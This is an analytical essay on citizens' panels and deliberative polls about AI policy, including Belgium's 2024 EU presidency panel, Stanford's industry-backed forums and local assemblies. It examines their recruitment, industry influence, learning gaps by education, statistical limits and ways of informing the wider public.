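Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI between February and April 2024, while it was chairing the Council of the EU. The foreign ministry invited 60 people to Brussels for three weekends and asked them for a shared vision of AI in Europe. Unlike in a deliberative poll, members wrote and voted on a common text, and there was no control group.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes a panel whose organizers worked harder than Stanford to find people who don't usually take part. They drew 16,200 people by lot, half of them from groups with lower socioeconomic status, because such people are less inclined to join. They paid each member 320 euros and provided child care and, for those who lived far away, a hotel room. Even so, only 7 percent of those invited signed up. Ten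 of the 60 members had no more than a lower secondary education, while a proportionate share would have been about 13.

The panel agreed on nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that governments should teach people of all ages how it works. Members called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested a tax on AI profits. They also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high-risk under the AI Act, but EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met.

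Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the sessions and criticized them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They reported that members got no briefing material at the start and that a reading list included books by executives of Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none were trade unionists or digital rights campaigners. When members turned out to be rather negative about AI, the organizers changed the speakers for the last weekend to restore what they saw as balance.

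By the end, members' average trust in AI had risen from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their belief that it threatened jobs had fallen from 2.9 to 1.5. The organizers took this as proof that panels transform people, but a favorable set of speakers could equally explain the change. Members of the Stanford and Meta forum also grew more positive about AI, though by much less, and Meta, the company behind that forum, sells AI products.

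Petit and Oleart go further and argue that the panel served to build support for policies that large technology companies already wanted. The panel's call for more investment in European AI fits that description, but its attack on monopolies and its demand for stricter treatment of deepfakes do not, so the organizers can't have controlled the outcome completely.

Officials promised little in return. Petit and Oleart report that a representative of the foreign ministry guaranteed to pass the work on to politicians. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, took part in the closing event and spoke in favor of "transparent places to discuss" AI, according to AGE Platform's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. The members had asked for more, writing that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to follow up.

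### Later panels

One of the larger recent panels took place in November 2025, when 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the project. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that members favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Members also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

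Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing papers, a better safeguard than Belgium had. The companies' responses were as vague as Meta's had been in 2024. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of what the company already focused on. None of the companies quoted in Stanford's announcement named a product it would change. The most definite outcome was a plan to hold another forum in 2026 with more companies.

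A panel attached to a government that has a decision to make may have better prospects. In spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent about 40 hours writing recommendations on how the county should use AI in its own administration, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) published 20 proposals by 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland, but no authority had to respond to them because the main organizer was a university.

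In Colorado, members of the public and organized interests considered the same law at about the same time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the state's 2024 AI act, which regulates software that helps decide matters such as hiring and housing. The poll included 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. That autumn, the governor brought together business, education and consumer-rights advocates to rewrite the law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that the advocates agreed unanimously on a new framework in March 2026, and their proposal went to the legislature. The governor had asked them to find a compromise. They may have taken some account of the poll, but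 its 254 participants had been given no role in rewriting the law.

### Do less educated members learn as much?

A panel removes one source of the knowledge gap, because everyone who attends gets the same material, whereas people choose for themselves whether to take a voluntary course. Some members may still learn more from it than others. The Stanford and Meta forum tested members with five questions on chatbots before and after, which could have shown whether this happened, but Chang and colleagues give the gains only by country.

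| Country | Members with some higher education | Average correct before | Average correct after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 23% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 3.7 |
| Spain | 54% | 35.1% | 44.6% | 9.5 |
| Germany | not recorded | 36.4% | 47.8% | 11.4 |
| United States | 68% | 40.7% | 50.1% | 9.5 |

The Brazilians had the least schooling, knew the least at the start and learned the least. The gap between them and the Americans grew from about 11 points to 16.5, as the knowledge gap hypothesis would predict. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the countries differ in many other ways, and the Brazilian discussions or translated briefing papers may have been worse. Within a country, less educated members could have learned as much as anyone else.

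Overall, the gains were modest. After a weekend of discussion, the average American got half the questions right, even though all the answers were in the briefing papers. The researchers didn't compare members' test scores with those of the control groups, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice.

Chang and colleagues break down opinions by education and find that the differences between education groups generally changed little. Some of their figures are almost worthless because they rest on so few people. They report that Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less favorable than others to predictable chatbots, but only about four of the 414 Spanish members had that level of education, as did 11 members in the United States. A forum that attracts so few people with little schooling can't show how such people would fare in one.

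Stanford has every member's test answers and education level, so it could publish the missing comparison without holding another forum. Comparing members who never went beyond secondary school with everyone else would be most useful, since both groups are large enough to measure.

### Who dominates the discussion?

Some evidence supported Lynn Sanders's warning about confident speakers. In mock juries in the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues found that business owners talked more than laborers, and men more than women. Stanford's online platform tries to even out speaking time with an automated moderator that controls the queue of speakers and nudges people who haven't spoken, though it can't make people equally persuasive.

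Two studies of deliberative polls on other subjects reach different conclusions because they measure different things. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) tested whether small groups in 21 deliberative polls moved toward the opinions that their more advantaged members had held at the start, and found no regular tendency to do so. Fishkin, a co-author, had an obvious interest in the result, but the test is sensible, and a strong effect should have shown up in so many groups.

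Gerber and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll*, scored what people said at a European deliberative poll held in 2009. Working-class participants were less likely to argue to a high standard, for instance by giving reasons for their views. Participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion contained well-reasoned arguments. More advantaged participants may therefore supply more of the reasons even if the group doesn't adopt their views.

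In Belgium, for example, one panel member abstained from the vote on human oversight of AI although he agreed with the text. He felt he had been so little able to join in the debate that he couldn't support the results as a whole, even though the organizers had hired experienced facilitators and let everyone speak their own language. One member's experience isn't a fair basis for judging a panel of 60, but his abstention is a reminder that a nearly unanimous result can include people who merely went along with it.

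### Can a panel stand in for everyone else?

Supporters make two claims for panels. The first is that a panel shows what an informed public would think, as the statistical estimates of the 1990s tried to do, but by asking people who have actually heard the arguments. How well a panel does this depends partly on its size. The table gives the margin of error for a result near 50 percent, using the same formula as for the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys and assuming a perfectly random sample.

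| Panel | Members | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta, American members | 393 | ±4.9 points |
| Stanford on the Colorado law, national sample | 202 | ±6.9 points |
| Belgium | 60 | ±12.7 points |
| French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| Snohomish County | 29 | ±18.2 points |

If 60 percent of a panel of 40 favored a rule, a majority of an equally informed public might still oppose it. Small panels are better for learning what worries people and what compromises they would accept than for measuring opinion. Deliberative polls are large enough to measure opinion, but no panel is a random sample when nine in ten of those invited don't take part.

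The other claim is that a panel can guide people who never attend one. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued this in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). Nobody has time to study every issue, so citizens rely on parties, campaigners and other sources that usually want something from them. Panel members have no career or business at stake. They start out knowing about as little as everyone else, but they study the issue in depth, which others don't have time to do. Voters may therefore have good reason to trust the panel's conclusion and use it as a cue, as Californians used the insurance industry's position in 1988. Such a cue would be especially helpful on AI, because the AI industry's position is hard to read.

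Cristina Lafont rejects this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). In a line quoted by Petit and Oleart, she writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues that a panel requires everyone else to defer to it blindly. Its opinion is supposed to be worth more than a poll because its members have learned something, but that learning also makes them unlike the people they stand in for.

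The American results on chatbot memory show the problem. Before deliberating, 44 percent of members favored letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and 36 percent were opposed. Afterward, 34 percent were in favor and 52 percent were opposed. If Meta had followed the panel, it would, as far as anyone could tell, have gone against what its American users wanted. A user who liked the idea can't know whether a weekend of discussion would have changed her mind or left her among the 34 percent. Telling her that people like her thought about it and disagreed doesn't give her a reason she can assess.

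Warren and Gastil reasonably answer that people already defer to others on most subjects, often with less basis for trust. People can check how a panel was chosen, who paid for it and how large the majority was. If a panel drawn by lot, with balanced briefings and no industry sponsor, voted nine to one for safety tests, it would be odd to give the vote no weight. By the same standard, a forum that Meta arranged deserves less trust, and so does one whose organizers changed the speakers partway through.

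Lafont's objection is strongest when a panel's verdict replaces everyone else's. She would keep panels but use them to start or sharpen a public debate, for instance by showing where considered opinion differs from current policy, or by raising a new issue before most people have views on it. AI policy suits both uses, and the panel doesn't consent on anyone's behalf in either. The Belgian panel can speak for the 57 members who stayed to the end, but the other 11 million or so Belgians didn't authorize it to speak for them.

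### Telling everyone else

Oregon found a practical way to combine a panel with a public vote. From 2010, panels of about two dozen randomly selected voters each spent several days studying a ballot measure and wrote a page giving the main facts and the best arguments on each side. The state printed the page in the pamphlet it mails to voters. In the first year, 21 of the 24 members of one panel opposed a measure on longer prison sentences. Gastil and his colleagues found in an experiment that people who read the panel's page were less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed, so voters did not simply follow the panel.

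The mailing matters because a panel by itself reaches very few people. Paying Belgium's fee of 320 euros to each of its roughly 9 million adults would cost nearly 3 billion euros, before any other expenses. Mailing one page to each of its roughly 5 million households would cost about 5 million euros, assuming one euro per page for printing and delivery. The advocacy group demnext, in *New Paper*, counts more than 1,000 panels worldwide but concedes that they are "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale."

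Online methods are cheaper than panels. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a two-week process in which more than 1,500 people helped to write policy guidelines for about $10,000. At least 70 percent of every education group supported the results. Such a process is useful for finding common ground, but it gave participants much less time with experts and with one another than a panel does, and it still reached only a tiny share of the public.

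If a page is mailed to every household, people with more education could again learn more than others, but a page written by panel members might be easier to follow than one written by officials. Researchers could test this by sending different versions to randomly chosen households and quizzing people of different education levels a month later.

The Belgian members similarly wrote that most citizens knew little about how AI was developing or how governments planned to regulate it. They asked for a large public information effort, on paper and online, in places where people feel at home, such as community centers and retirement homes. The organizers had invited the press to all three weekends, but very few journalists came.
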